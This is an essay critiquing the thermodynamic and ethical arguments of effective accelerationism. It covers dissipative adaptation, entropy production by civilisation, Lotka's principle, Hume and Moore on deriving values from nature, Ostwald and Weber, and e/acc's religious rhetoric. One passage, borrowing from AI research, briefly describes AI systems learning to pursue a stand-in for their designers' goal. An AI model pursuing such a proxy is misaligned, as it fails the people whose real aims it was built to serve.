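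More fundamentally, Kolchinsky also shows that a replicator can't both multiply and come apart at constant rates per copy without breaking the laws of thermodynamics. A molecule that helps to assemble copies of itself must also help to take them apart by the same mechanism. Each copy therefore comes apart faster as the number of copies grows, but England's growth model requires that rate to stay constant.

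He objects to translating the general relation between irreversibility and entropy into growth and death rates, but not to the relation itself, which Ruelle had also accepted. I think he is right, at least for bacteria, because a limit that is wrong by a factor of tens of billions doesn't usefully constrain those rates.

### From a minimum cost to a tendency

The *Notes* also rely on a later paper, "Statistical Physics of Adaptation" (2016), by England and two colleagues. It is closer to what the founders need because it compares two futures. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a LessWrong post, goes through the paper's main equation term by term. It identifies no mistake in the derivation but questions whether the equation predicts much.

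A simplified version shows why. Suppose some matter in a starting state S can end up in arrangement A or arrangement B. Applying the microscopic rule to each route and dividing one by the other gives

*P*(S→A) / *P*(S→B) = exp(extra entropy produced on the way to A) × *P*(A→S) / *P*(B→S)

If the route to A produces 10 units more entropy than the route to B, the first factor is about 22,000. This must be where the founders got "exponentially". But the second factor can be any size. If A is 22,000 times less likely than B to return to the start, the two factors cancel and the futures are equally likely. If it is a million times less likely to return, B is about 45 times more likely than A, although A dissipates more.

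The full equation has four terms. An arrangement is more likely if it is close to thermal equilibrium, if it is easy to undo, if average dissipation is high along the routes that lead to it, and if dissipation varies little between those routes. The founders' principle includes only the third term. Living things are far from equilibrium and very hard to undo, so the first two terms generally make them less likely.

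The dissipation in the equation is also only the energy that matter absorbed and gave off while reaching an arrangement, and the arrangement needn't keep dissipating energy afterwards. Making a steel beam takes a lot of heat, but the beam can then sit in a wall for a century without using any energy. Jezos and bayeslord want something different, futures in which matter keeps capturing and burning more free energy.

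The equation covers matter that receives usable energy from outside and releases heat to its surroundings. The Earth fits this description because the Sun shines on it. According to the LessWrong post, the universe as a whole doesn't, because as far as anyone knows nothing outside it supplies energy. So when the founders write about what "the universe" favours, they apply the equation to a system it clearly doesn't cover.

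England's group looked for the tendency in simulations. In *Spontaneous fine-tuning to environment in many-species chemical reaction networks* (2017), Jordan Horowitz and England simulated mixtures of chemicals with randomly chosen reactions. An outside energy source could drive the reactions strongly, but only at rare combinations of concentrations. Over time the mixtures drifted towards extremes, and some reached those rare combinations much more often than chance would suggest. In *Self-organized resonance during search of a diverse chemical space* (2017), Tal Kachman, Jeremy Owen and England simulated jostling particles that could form and break bonds while a regular force shook them. The particles tended to form structures that resonated with the shaking, and the extra energy these structures absorbed helped to stabilise them.

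These results show that dissipative adaptation can happen, but not how often, since the researchers designed environments in which a well-tuned arrangement could draw on a hidden supply of energy.

*Low rattling* (Pavel Chvykov, England and colleagues, 2021) reports a later experiment that changed the theory. Small robots with flapping arms, confined in a ring, moved by pushing against one another and kept falling into a few orderly, repeating patterns of movement. The paper explains this with rattling, a measure of how randomly a group moves when something drives it. A group that rattles a lot soon moves into another configuration, so it spends most of its time in configurations that rattle little. Low rattling isn't the same as high dissipation, because a group can also rattle little by absorbing little energy. The newer principle therefore gives even less support to the idea that matter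 seeks to burn more energy.

In *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*, Marco Baiesi and Christian Maes (2018) studied models of molecular motors, daily body clocks and the way senses adjust to a constant stimulus. In each they found conditions under which more dissipation made the system work worse. Their examples rule out a general law that more dissipation makes living things function better, though it may do so in particular cases.

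In 2014 England told Quanta Magazine that if you shine light on a random clump of atoms for long enough, it shouldn't be so surprising that you get a plant. But he has resisted attempts to draw a world view from his work. After Dan Brown put a fictional version of him in the novel *Origin*, England, who is an Orthodox Jew, wrote in The Wall Street Journal in 2017 to object to the use of his physics as an argument against God. He held that physics can't address everything that needs saying about human life. His 2013 paper came out nine years before e/acc began, and he has made no widely known comment on the movement.

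### How much entropy does civilisation produce?

Suppose that the universe did favour whatever produces entropy fastest. Civilisation would still be a poor candidate, as a rough calculation shows.

Sunlight reaches the Earth at about 1,361 watts per square metre. The Earth intercepts it over a disc of about 1.28 × 10¹⁴ square metres, for a total of 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. It reflects about 30% of that and absorbs the other 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts. Civilisation uses 1.9 × 10¹³ watts, or 0.016% of what the Earth absorbs.

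Comparing entropy gives much the same result. Sunlight leaves the Sun's surface at about 5,800 kelvin, and the Earth sends the energy back into space at an effective temperature of about 255 kelvin. Using the same rule as for the coffee, heat divided by temperature, the Earth's sunlight produces roughly 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules per kelvin of entropy every second. Civilisation's energy ends up as heat at about 288 kelvin, which produces 6.6 × 10¹⁰ joules per kelvin every second. The Sun's brightness varies by about 0.1% over its eleven-year cycle, a change several times larger than humanity's contribution.

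Solar power hardly adds to the total, because the ground would have turned the same sunlight into heat anyway. The LessWrong post makes this point about a tree. Its leaves store some of the light's energy as sugar and later burn the sugar, so all the energy eventually becomes heat, as it would in one step on bare soil. Plants can change the total by changing how much light a surface reflects, but that isn't a reason for plants to exist. Mercury is smaller than the Earth but closer to the Sun, so it receives about as much sunlight in total, and it has no life.

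A supporter of e/acc could correctly reply that the Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light, that most of the rest travels off into space, and that a civilisation that surrounded the Sun with collectors would turn it into low-temperature heat much sooner. This would raise entropy production by a huge factor. But dropping matter into a black hole is an easier way to make entropy, so anyone who sincerely wanted to maximise it would drop civilisation into the nearest one. Black holes hold vastly more entropy than all the stars, and a black hole's entropy grows with the square of its mass. A bacterium produces about 3 × 10¹¹ units of entropy when it copies itself. Dropping its dry mass, 0.3 picograms, into a black hole ten times as heavy as the Sun would produce about 3 × 10³², a billion trillion times as much.

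### Fisher, Friston and maximum entropy production

The founders rest part of their case for competition on Fisher's theorem, but the *Notes* omit that Fisher's own version concerns only the *additive genetic* variance, the part of the variation that parents reliably pass on to their offspring. In places with malaria, for example, people who inherit one copy of the sickle-cell gene resist the disease, people with none are vulnerable to it, and people with two have a serious blood disorder. Once the gene reaches a stable frequency, fitness still varies a great deal, but selection no longer raises the average, because the fittest people have one copy and two such parents will have a one-copy child only half the time.

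Fisher also separated the direct effect of selection from the effects of environmental change, as the geneticist George Price explained in 1972. If rivals improve or a new disease arrives, average fitness can fall while the theorem remains true. There are good reasons to want variety in an economy, especially when nobody knows which idea will work, but the theorem can't show that a particular regulation slows progress, and it contains no term for energy.

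Friston's free energy, which Verdon now relies on, is mathematically different from thermodynamic free energy. *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, 2022) defines variational free energy as an upper bound on "surprisal", the negative logarithm of a probability. If a fish has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in some state, the surprisal of that state is ln(1,000), or about 6.9. Being out of water has a high surprisal for a fish, and a fish that stays there will die. The two kinds of free energy share a name because both combine an average energy with an entropy. But in Friston's version the "energy" is the logarithm of a probability, not a physical energy that can do work.

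The theory also doesn't favour intelligent things over simple ones. Ramstead and colleagues apply it to physical things in general, which look "as if" they were making inferences about their surroundings. They describe it as formalising the truism that "on average, systems will do what it is that they do on average". The theory may be useful for building models, but a truism about what systems do is not a reason for a civilisation to capture more energy.

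The principle of maximum entropy production sounds closest to what e/acc needs. It holds that a driven system with several possible steady states will settle into the one that produces entropy fastest. The principle has had some success in modelling climate. In 1975 Garth Paltridge used a version of it to reproduce the rough pattern of temperatures from the equator to the poles, and in 2001 Ralph Lorenz and colleagues applied it to Mars and Saturn's moon Titan.

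No one has derived the maximum entropy production principle as a general law, however. Roderick Dewar offered a derivation in 2003, but Geoffrey Grinstein and Ralph Linsker argued in 2007 that it contained errors. An older theorem by Ilya Prigogine shows that some systems close to equilibrium settle where entropy production is lowest, not highest. Physicists also have no generally useful definition of entropy for systems far from equilibrium, as Ruelle notes. The May 2026 preprint on the Kardashev scale assumes the principle, so it can't count as evidence for it.

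### Are capture, dissipation and persistence the same aim?

When effective accelerationists appeal to physics, they talk about capturing free energy, dissipating it and persisting, often all together. Organisms need to do some of each, but anyone who tried to maximise all three would soon have to choose among them.

A tree stores some of the energy it captures as wood, which can delay that energy's dissipation for decades. Dissipation can also shorten a thing's life. A star ten times as heavy as the Sun shines thousands of times more brightly and burns out in tens of millions of years, while the Sun lasts about ten billion. A diamond captures no energy and lasts longer than either.

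The conflict is sharpest for a civilisation with a fixed stock of fuel. If it has access to free energy *E* and uses it at a constant power *P*, it lasts for a time *E* / *P*, so doubling its power halves its lifetime. The total entropy it produces by the end is about the same at either speed, so acceleration only produces it sooner.

Verdon's supporters can fairly answer that growth increases *E*. A civilisation that stayed on one planet would leave nearly all the available free energy out of reach, and stars are using up theirs now, so someone who values persistence has a good reason to expand. But once the civilisation reached other stars, it would last longest by putting them out and saving their fuel. It would need a low *P* and a large *E*, whereas a civilisation moves up the Kardashev scale only by raising *P*.

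### Lotka's principle

The founders would do better to drop Crooks and rely on ecology. In 1922 the mathematician and biologist Alfred Lotka argued that natural selection tends to increase the total flow of energy through living systems. An organism that can capture unused energy will leave more descendants than its rivals, and as such organisms spread, the whole system captures more. The ecologist Howard Odum later developed this into the maximum power principle. In *The maximum power principle predicts the outcomes of two-species competition experiments* (2008), John DeLong found that the principle fitted the results of laboratory contests between pairs of species.

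This regularity is real, and much of human history seems to fit it. Farming societies displaced foragers over much of the world, and states that used coal and steam power conquered states that didn't. Someone could accept every criticism of the founders' thermodynamics and still expect societies that use more energy to outcompete those that use less.

Lotka's argument, though, holds only as long as some energy and matter remain unused. Where the supply is limited, he wrote, the advantage goes to organisms that use their share most efficiently, like the thrifty bacterium in a famine. Odum's version also concerns *useful* power, the energy that goes into growth, upkeep and getting more energy, so an organism gains nothing by simply wasting more heat.

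The explanation is again natural selection, within limits set by thermodynamics. Selection needs a population of rivals that vary, reproduce and sometimes fail. Companies and states partly fit that description, but a planet's civilisation as a whole has no known competitors. Selection also stops if the rivalry ends, so Lotka's principle can't by itself guarantee that no single AI will ever defeat all its rivals.

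## If the universe had such a tendency, should anyone serve it?

Even if the physics were right, and a future became more likely the more energy its inhabitants captured, the founders would still need a separate argument for their conclusion that people should help the process along.

### The missing premise

The Scottish philosopher David Hume described the difficulty in 1740, in the third book of his *Treatise of human nature*. He had noticed that writers on morality would make claims about what is the case and then, without warning, switch to claims about what ought to be. He thought they owed their readers an explanation of how the second kind of claim followed from the first, and they usually gave none.

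The founders' argument has the same gap. In short, they argue that people should accelerate because the universe makes a future more probable if matter captures more energy in it. This would follow if people should help to bring about whatever the universe makes probable, but hardly anyone believes that. Physics makes it very probable that an unrepaired old bridge will fall down, and engineers treat that as a reason to repair it.

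A supporter could choose a better premise, such as "people should help civilisation to last". Physics then becomes useful, because a lasting civilisation needs a source of free energy. But physics only helps with the means to an end that the supporter has chosen. Andreessen and others who want growth for people's sake are already in this position, so Hume's point doesn't apply to them.

Some philosophers deny that the gap between "is" and "ought" is absolute. In 1964 John Searle argued that if Jones has promised to pay Smith five dollars, it follows that Jones ought to pay him. Even if Searle was right, his example works because people have a practice of promising, with rules about what a promise commits them to. It doesn't show that anyone ought to serve a tendency of the universe, because nobody has made the universe a promise.

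In his 1903 book *Principia Ethica*, the English philosopher G. E. Moore approached the problem through the meaning of "good". Suppose someone says that "good" just means "pleasant". We can still sensibly ask whether a particular pleasant thing is good. If the two words meant the same, that would be as silly as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. The founders' standards also leave open whether something is good. If a civilisation captures half its star's light, we can sensibly ask whether that is good, and we might first want to know whether it runs on slave labour. If a dictatorship has persisted for a thousand years, most people would say that its persistence was bad.

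In the chapter *Naturalistic Ethics*, Moore criticised people who thought that we ought to develop in the direction evolution is taking us. He found the same mistake in the physicist John Tyndall, who had recommended that people conform to the laws of matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* explains that Moore also accused Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, of making the mistake about pleasure, so effective altruists can't take much comfort from his criticism.

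Verdon could answer that he is making a discovery about goodness, not defining a word. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it was. This is a good objection to Moore, so his open question can't settle the matter alone. But chemists had evidence, because the structure of H₂O explains how water boils, freezes and dissolves salt. Verdon would have to show that persistence similarly explains most of what people are surest is good. It poorly explains why an evening among friends can be good even if it leaves no trace a year later.

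### The doctor who declined to treat cancer

A reader who commented on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* proposed a parallel case in which your mother has cancer. Her doctor says he could treat it but that doing so would be wrong, because it is the "will of the universe" that the cancer consume her and that the nitrogen, carbon and phosphorus in her body feed younger living things. He says little about cancer and spends the visit explaining nitrogen mineralisation, in which microbes turn the nitrogen in dead tissue into forms that plants can use.

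The doctor's soil science is correct, but his argument fails, and knowing more about soil wouldn't improve it. For the same reason, the founders couldn't repair their last step by correcting what they say about the Crooks theorem.

Sympathisers think comparisons like this miss the point. When someone made a similar objection about viruses, another reader replied that e/acc holds that life is worth expanding, which a virus that wiped out humanity would hinder. E/acc doesn't tell people to let things happen just because the universe wills them, the reader said. By that reasoning, the doctor should treat his patient. In the LessWrong discussion *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a commenter accused critics of showing little curiosity about what Jezos thinks, and pointed to the founders' wish to maintain "the very special state of matter that is life and intelligence itself".

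This reading is better, and it fits Verdon's later emphasis on persistence. But the doctor now treats her because life is valuable, not because of what the universe favours. Her treatment also depends on what has to persist. If it's civilisation as a whole, the doctor might ask whether an elderly patient is worth the energy. The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley saw this in the 1890s, when he wrote that people who use the "cosmic process" to justify removing the weak must, if they are consistent, count the physician "a mischievous preserver of the unfit". There is no sign that Verdon wants doctors to reason this way, but his standard doesn't rule it out, so he must be relying on some other value that does.

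### Spencer and Huxley

Huxley was objecting to an ethics that many of his contemporaries drew from evolution. Its best-known advocate was Herbert Spencer, the English philosopher who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest". According to Moore, Spencer's ideal was "Quantity of life, measured in breadth as well as in length". This is close to Verdon's standard for civilisations, which also combines size with duration.

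Spencer was more careful than this makes him sound. Moore himself thought the French philosopher Jean-Marie Guyau was a clearer example of the mistake. In some passages, Spencer wrote that conduct that promotes life is good only if life contains more pleasure than pain, so the amount of life is a sign of what matters, which is pleasure. Verdon reverses this and treats pleasure as an unreliable sign of persistence.

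Huxley had spent decades defending Darwin in public, so the conclusion of his 1893 Oxford lecture, *Evolution and Ethics*, surprised people. Andrew Seth, in *Man's Place in the Cosmos*, thought it had the air of a recantation. Huxley accepted that moral feelings had evolved, but said that immoral feelings had too, and that "the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist". So learning where our feelings came from doesn't tell us which of them to act on.

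Huxley also thought the word "fittest" had confused people, because it sounds like "best" but only means suited to the conditions. If the climate cooled enough, he said, the fittest plants might be lichens, diatoms (single-celled algae) and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red. The founders' word "favors" can be misread in the same way.

He concluded that societies make moral progress by fighting the cosmic process, using laws and customs to help as many people as possible survive. He complained of a "fanatical individualism" whose followers seriously debated whether a community could make a member contribute to its upkeep, or even "prevent him from doing his best to destroy it".

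Leslie Stephen, in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence*, worried that humanity would lose a fight with the cosmos. The American philosopher John Dewey raised a deeper problem in his own *Evolution and Ethics* (1898), rejecting Huxley's sharp split between the cosmic process and the ethical one because people who cooperate and make laws are part of nature too.

Dewey's point implies that building intelligent machines is natural, which an accelerationist might welcome, but it also implies that regulating them is natural. If everything people do belongs to the cosmic process, that includes both building a data centre and refusing it planning permission, so no one can use the "will of the universe" to choose between them.

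### Ostwald and Weber

The closest precedent for thermodynamic teleology is the work of Wilhelm Ostwald, a German chemist who won the Nobel Prize in 1909. According to the encyclopedia article *Ostwald, Wilhelm (1853–1932)*, he based his theory of values on the law of entropy and thought that the concept of value would be meaningless in a world where time could run backwards. Because lost free energy can't be recovered, he thought civilisation's task was to avoid waste, and his "energetic imperative" was "Don't waste energy, use it".

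Ostwald considered this rule better than Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, which says roughly that you should act only on principles you could want everyone to follow. He derived fairness from his own rule, arguing that unfair treatment provokes opposition, which wastes energy.

Ostwald and the founders of e/acc drew nearly opposite advice from much the same physics. Ostwald wanted people to preserve free energy, and regarded burning coal as squandering an inheritance. The founders described turning more free energy into entropy faster as "more optimal". Verdon's recent interest in intelligence per watt brings him closer to Ostwald, though the second law hasn't changed. If the same law can be used to support either programme, people must be choosing between them on other grounds.

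The German sociologist Max Weber reviewed Ostwald's book on culture in *"Energetic" Theories of Culture* (1909). He defined "naturalism" as the attempt to derive value judgements from scientific facts, and treated the book as a typical case. Ostwald's main measure of progress was the share of raw energy that does something useful, which was about 2% for a petroleum lamp and 10% for a gas lamp with an incandescent mantle. He called this share the *Güteverhältnis*. Jon Mark Mikkelsen, who co-translated the review, argues in his *Translator's Note to "Energetic" Theories of Culture* (1984) that the term seems to mean only efficiency, but that *Güte* also means "goodness", and that Ostwald used such wordplay to turn a description into praise.

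Weber tested Ostwald's measure on a beautifully made table. The table contains no more usable energy than a lump of wood of the same size, and making it used up a lot of energy that nobody can recover, so by Ostwald's standard it is a waste. He then applied the measure to criminal justice. If the aim is to keep order with the least energy, hanging offenders is better than building prisons and paying guards. Weber said that Ostwald could reject this conclusion only by relying on values that didn't come from energetics.

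Ostwald had also written that the general problem for living things is to secure the longest possible life, counting the species as a collective whole. This is very close to Verdon's idea of persistence. Weber replied, "So what do I care about 'the species'?" He left open whether people should care about it, but denied that any ratio of energies could oblige them to.

Janet Stewart, in *Sociology, Culture and Energy*, blames Weber's scornful review for sociologists' long neglect of Ostwald, who she thinks has a lot to offer the study of energy in society. Weber himself agreed that it was worth drawing up the energy accounts of technical and economic development. Someone can learn from those accounts, or from e/acc's interest in energy, without adopting Ostwald's ethics or e/acc's.

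### Why urge what nobody can stop?

Verdon calls progress "inevitable", and in 2022 the founders wrote that higher forms of intelligence would be "naturally statistically favored". If so, it's odd that they campaign for progress and worry so much about decels. The German legal philosopher Rudolf Stammler raised a similar puzzle for Marxism in the 1890s. Nobody organises a party to bring about an eclipse of the moon, yet Marxists organised parties to bring about socialism, which they thought was bound to come.

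Supporters might answer that only the final outcome is certain, and that people can still affect the speed and the route. This answer is consistent, since doctors can prolong lives even though everyone eventually dies. Weber's view of technology also supports it, because he insisted that how people use inventions depends on their interests, which can change, as well as on what is technically possible.

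But if speed is up to us, supporters have to show that faster is better, and they can't do so by saying the outcome is inevitable. Wanting civilisation to last gives them little reason to hurry. If it could last a billion years, a delay of a thousand years would take up at most a millionth of that time. The delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of lasting that long by more than one in a million.

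Waiting also has dangers. Suppose that war, disease and similar threats have a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending civilisation each year, and that AI would remove this danger. Waiting a thousand years would then carry a risk of almost 10%. Different numbers would give a different answer, so someone who values persistence has to compare the risks of going ahead with the risks of waiting before deciding how fast to go.

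Verdon's slogan "accelerate or die" suggests another answer, that the process will leave behind anyone who resists it. But this doesn't apply to a restriction that binds everyone, because then no rival gets ahead. The founders especially fear a world government that would hold technology back in this way. If such a government could last, progress on Earth isn't inevitable. If it would soon collapse, they have less to fear, although they could still object to the harm it did in the meantime.

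If "inevitable" only means that some civilisation will spread to the stars, this will happen without our help, and the reason to accelerate must be that we want that civilisation to be ours. That wish is understandable, but it is a preference for our own side and has nothing to do with serving the universe.

A supporter could also say that the urging is part of the process. The Russian Marxist Georgi Plekhanov answered Stammler in roughly this way. Unlike an eclipse, a revolution happens because of what people do, so it can be both certain and in need of organisers. This removes the contradiction. But the people who campaign for a pause are just as much a part of the process, so the argument gives someone deciding which side to join no reason to pick either.

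### Can persistence stand on its own?

Supporters have better arguments than an appeal to the will of the universe. They can point out that every ethical system starts from some value its followers can't prove. A utilitarian can't prove from neuroscience that suffering is bad, so it would be unfair to demand that Verdon prove from physics that persistence is good.

This is right, so he is entitled to start from persistence. But he then has to give up the claim that his starting point is more scientific than anyone else's, and let people compare starting points by what they imply. The badness of suffering explains why torture is wrong even when the victim lives to a hundred. Persistence doesn't explain that, at least not without a long argument about how torture affects civilisation.

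The most serious argument for serving such a tendency is that every other value depends on persistence. There can be no love, justice or music if nobody is left. People therefore do have a reason to care about survival, whatever else they care about, and that reason doesn't depend on any physics.

However, a precondition of something good needn't be what makes it good. A concert can't happen without oxygen, but the oxygen isn't what makes the concert good. The argument also supports a narrower view than Verdon's. A person who values music has a reason to want musicians and listeners to survive, but no reason to prefer a longer-lasting universe that contains neither. People who warn of an AI catastrophe also start from the premise that everything else depends on certain conditions, which they fear AI could destroy.

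Supporters can also say that a measurable standard protects us from self-deception. People easily persuade themselves that whatever benefits them is just, and an official who promises to promote "wellbeing" can make the word mean almost anything. A figure in watts is harder to fudge, which is a real advantage and explains some of the Kardashev scale's appeal to engineers.

But people can be misled by a number too, if they don't ask why someone chose it. Weber made this objection to the work of Ernest Solvay, a Belgian industrialist whom Ostwald admired. Solvay had devised formulas for the energy that each person contributes to society, including a coefficient for how socially useful that energy was. Weber was willing to overlook that nobody could measure some of the quantities. He thought the project was worthless because the coefficient was Solvay's personal opinion expressed as mathematics,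 and he remarked that he and Solvay would surely choose different ones. Verdon's proposals raise the same problem, because someone who multiplies power by intelligence per watt has already decided that intelligence matters and kindness doesn't.

Measurable targets also distort behaviour. Nikita Khrushchev complained that when Soviet planners set targets for chandeliers by weight, factories made them as heavy as they could. The founders of e/acc themselves use this sort of problem as an argument against central planning.

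### Energy as a stand-in for what people want

A commenter on LessWrong has suggested how someone might come to value energy for its own sake. People begin by liking things such as health, comfort and knowledge, without being able to say exactly why. They notice that these tend to go with greater energy use. Energy is much easier to measure, so they start using it as a proxy for what they care about. After a while they forget that it was a proxy and pursue it even where it no longer goes with the things they liked. When the two conflict, they choose the proxy and start to think of their original wishes as the mistake.

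The commenter called this "inner misalignment", borrowing the term from AI researchers, who have a similar worry that a system will learn to pursue a stand-in for the goal its designers had in mind. The commenter also thought arguing about the physics missed the point, because correcting it would only produce an equally strange philosophy with more consistent jargon.

This is a guess about psychology that nobody has tested on e/acc's supporters, but it works well as a criticism of the argument. It explains why the movement can seem so reasonable at first. In a poor country, more energy means refrigerated vaccines and lit classrooms, so more energy and better lives do go together over a wide range. It also shows where to expect trouble, at the point where extra energy stops helping anyone.

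The commenter predicted that a committed accelerationist would reverse the story and say that energy was the goal all along, and that love and friendship are the deviations. Verdon's view of pleasure and pain comes close to this, with persistence in place of energy, so each side now accuses the other of mistaking a proxy for the goal.

Verdon may well be right about why animals evolved to feel pleasure and pain, but people aren't bound by the reason a feeling evolved. Sexual desire evolved because it led to offspring, yet couples who know this and use contraception aren't making a mistake. The reason a feeling evolved would bind us only if we already owed something to the process that produced it, and Verdon needs to prove that we do.

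### A mindless replicator

Imagine a solar-powered machine that collects a kilowatt and builds one copy of itself every year. Each copy does the same. If they never ran short of materials or space, the machines would capture the Sun's whole output in less than 80 years. They would then score about 2.06 on the Kardashev scale, compared with 0.73 for humanity today. Suppose too that the machines feel nothing, that they have taken apart the Earth and everyone on it to make room, and that they repair themselves, deflect asteroids and last for billions of years.

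If simple machines with no experiences won out, that would be a triumph by the standards of energy and persistence. Supporters will say that machines this simple would lose to smarter rivals, but we can suppose that the machines are clever enough to plan and invent and still have no experiences. The founders predict that conscious systems would outcompete such machines. Even if that is right, it doesn't answer whether it would be bad if the mindless machines won.

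If the founders think a civilisation of machines without consciousness would be bad, then consciousness matters to them independently of energy and persistence. They probably do think so, since they wrote in the *Notes* of carrying "the light of consciousness/intelligence" to the stars. They could consistently say instead that nothing of value would be missing, but almost everyone who has adopted the label because they want people to be richer and healthier would disagree. If consciousness does matter to them, they have a reason to find out whether machines can have it before handing civilisation over, even if that takes a while.

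## In what sense is it religious, and how seriously is it meant?

Much of e/acc's language sounds religious, including the founders' wish to carry the "light of consciousness" to the stars. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord wrote that the movement is about "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process". On Twitter, Jezos variously called it "a meta-religion", "a form of spirituality" and "not a cult".

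Verdon's most striking phrase is "thermodynamic god". Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024), the introduction to a December 2024 interview, opens with a post in which he tells rivals that they claim to be building "an artificial god in the human image", while his own side "is building the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us". Reason doesn't date the post, so the phrase may be much older than the interview.

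### Doctrine, jokes and insults

One way to tell whether a religious word expresses a belief is to check whether the speaker makes the same claim elsewhere without that word. The table applies this test where possible. Many of its examples come from the July 2026 Manifold interview, including one from the host, Steve Hsu.

| Words | Who used them, and when | Subject | Kind of remark |
|---|---|---|---|
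| "faith" | Jezos and bayeslord, 2022 | the process of adaptation | doctrine |
| "will of the universe" | Jezos and bayeslord, 2022 | a bias towards larger, smarter civilisations | doctrine, in the founders' own quotation marks |
| "patron saint" | Andreessen, 2023 | Jezos | joking praise |
| "thermodynamic god" | Jezos, by December 2024 | the process that produced life | a joke that expresses a doctrine |
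| "destiny" | Verdon, 2026 | climbing the Kardashev scale | doctrine |
| "gospel" | Verdon, 2026 | Elon Musk's plans for SpaceX | joking praise |
| "saved" | Verdon, 2026 | former doomers who had written to him | apparently sincere |
| "Mecca" | Hsu, 2026 | Berkeley, California | a joke about opponents |
| "cult", "excommunicated" | Verdon, 2026 | people who fear AI | an attack on opponents |

The post about the thermodynamic god ends with "We are not the same", a catchphrase from an internet meme. The post also works as an advertisement, since Verdon's company designs what he calls thermodynamic computers. But he made the same claim to Manifold without mentioning a god, saying that the progress he considers inevitable is also "the process that gave rise to us". So the god is a nickname for the process. Unlike most gods, the process isn't aware of us, but it resembles a creator in that it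 made us and we can't defeat it.

Baker-White reported Andreessen's use of the phrase "patron saint" in her article on Verdon's identity. He can't have meant it very solemnly, because his manifesto's list of patron saints includes John Galt, a character in an Ayn Rand novel.

Hsu recorded the interview at Lighthaven, a Berkeley venue popular with people who worry about AI, and joked that he'd had to barricade the door against an army of doomers. When he called the city Mecca, Verdon replied that they were "in the belly of the beast". Both men were having fun, but comparing the city to Mecca implies that their opponents are the ones with a religion.

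### Which parts of a religion does it have?

Scholars have never agreed on what a religion is. In 1871 the anthropologist Edward Tylor proposed a minimum definition, belief in spiritual beings. E/acc clearly doesn't meet it, since Verdon calls himself a materialist and thinks an accurate enough simulation of a brain would capture the person. The sociologist Émile Durkheim thought Tylor's definition too narrow because some forms of Buddhism do without gods. In 1912 he defined religion as beliefs and practices about sacred things that unite people in a single moral community. Later scholars, such as Ninian Smart, listed typical features of religions and accepted that a religion may lack a few.

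By the last approach, e/acc looks religious in its ideas but hardly at all in its practices. It has an account of origins, in which matter that absorbed energy became life and then civilisation, and it gives history a direction, towards more intelligence and more captured energy. Its final state is vaguer. Jezos and bayeslord call the technocapital singularity an "asymptotic limit", a mathematical term for something a process approaches but may never reach. In physics, the final state is heat death, in which no free energy remains anywhere, but the founders leave it out of the *Notes*.

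Followers of e/acc also have duties. Hsu asked Verdon what he would tell a talented young man frightened by the people in Berkeley. Verdon's "prescription" was to find whatever would most help civilisation up the Kardashev scale and follow that "gradient" through life. He suggested rocket companies, biotechnology, the less "doomer-y" AI labs or a return to university to study biophysics. This resembles the Protestant idea of a calling, in which ordinary work serves a higher purpose. But most religions also have teachings on how to treat parents, whom people may marry and what they owe strangers, and e/acc has almost none.

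The community is real but loosely organized. Early members met on Twitter Spaces to talk about what Jezos, in the diyhpl.us transcript, called "the meaning of life and where this is all going". Anyone can join by adding "e/acc" to a profile, and no authority can expel them. By late 2023 there were at least seven "forks", a programmers' word for projects that copy another and then develop separately. Verdon welcomes these forks, which a church would call schisms.

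Adding the tag is also about the closest thing e/acc has to a ritual. Wilhelm Ostwald, the chemist who based an ethics on the second law a century earlier, went much further. He became president of the German Monist League, which wanted to replace Christianity with a scientific world view, and published a series of "Monist Sunday sermons". E/acc has no sermons and no ceremonies for births, weddings or funerals. It has no worship either, because a probability can't respond to prayer.

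It also offers little comfort to the bereaved. Verdon told the filmmakers that he doesn't need to live forever, because he is leaving behind "bits of information" that will outlast him by affecting culture and technology, and this brings him peace. He would happily upload his mind to a computer but isn't counting on it. This may console a well-known founder, but it would do little for the parents of a child who died at three and left almost no mark on culture or technology, whereas a Christian or Muslim funeral offers them some comfort.

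Lists like Smart's also fit many movements that are not usually called religions. Marxism has an account of origins, a direction for history, a final state and duties, and Marxist states held parades and embalmed leaders. E/acc does resemble a religion, but so do most political movements that claim to know where history is going.

### Teilhard, cosmism and the Turing Church

People had combined evolution with a cosmic purpose long before 2022. The best-known example is Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist who died in 1955. He thought evolution was producing ever more complex and conscious beings, and that human minds, linked by communication, were forming a thinking layer around the Earth. He expected these minds eventually to converge on what he called the Omega Point, which he identified with Christ.

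Teilhard and the founders both describe a universe that climbs towards intelligence, but they give entropy opposite roles. Teilhard thought that ordinary energy runs down, as physics requires, while a second, inner kind of energy draws things towards consciousness, which finally escapes the decay. The founders think the dissipation of energy drives the climb. Teilhard also insisted that individual persons would survive in the final union, while Verdon is comfortable with futures that contain no humans.

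Teilhard's mixture of science and faith drew criticism from both scientists and the Church. In 1961 the biologist Peter Medawar dismissed most of *The Phenomenon of Man* as nonsense, and in 1962 the Vatican warned readers about Teilhard's books. Medawar complained that Teilhard used scientific words such as "energy" without their scientific meanings. The founders of effective accelerationism are open to a similar complaint about "free energy" and "utility", although, unlike Teilhard, they don't need a second kind of energy that no instrument can detect.

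Russian cosmism, which began in the nineteenth century, is closer to e/acc in its enthusiasm for space travel. Its founder was Nikolai Fedorov, a devout librarian in Moscow, and its most famous adherent was Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out the basic equation of rocket flight. Fedorov wanted humanity to unite in a "common task", using science to bring back everyone who had ever died and settling them on other planets. He thought the living owed a debt to the dead, and he disliked the usual idea of progress because it let each generation profit from the dead and then forget them. Verdon, by contrast, told Manifold that people who don't accelerate will get "faded out".

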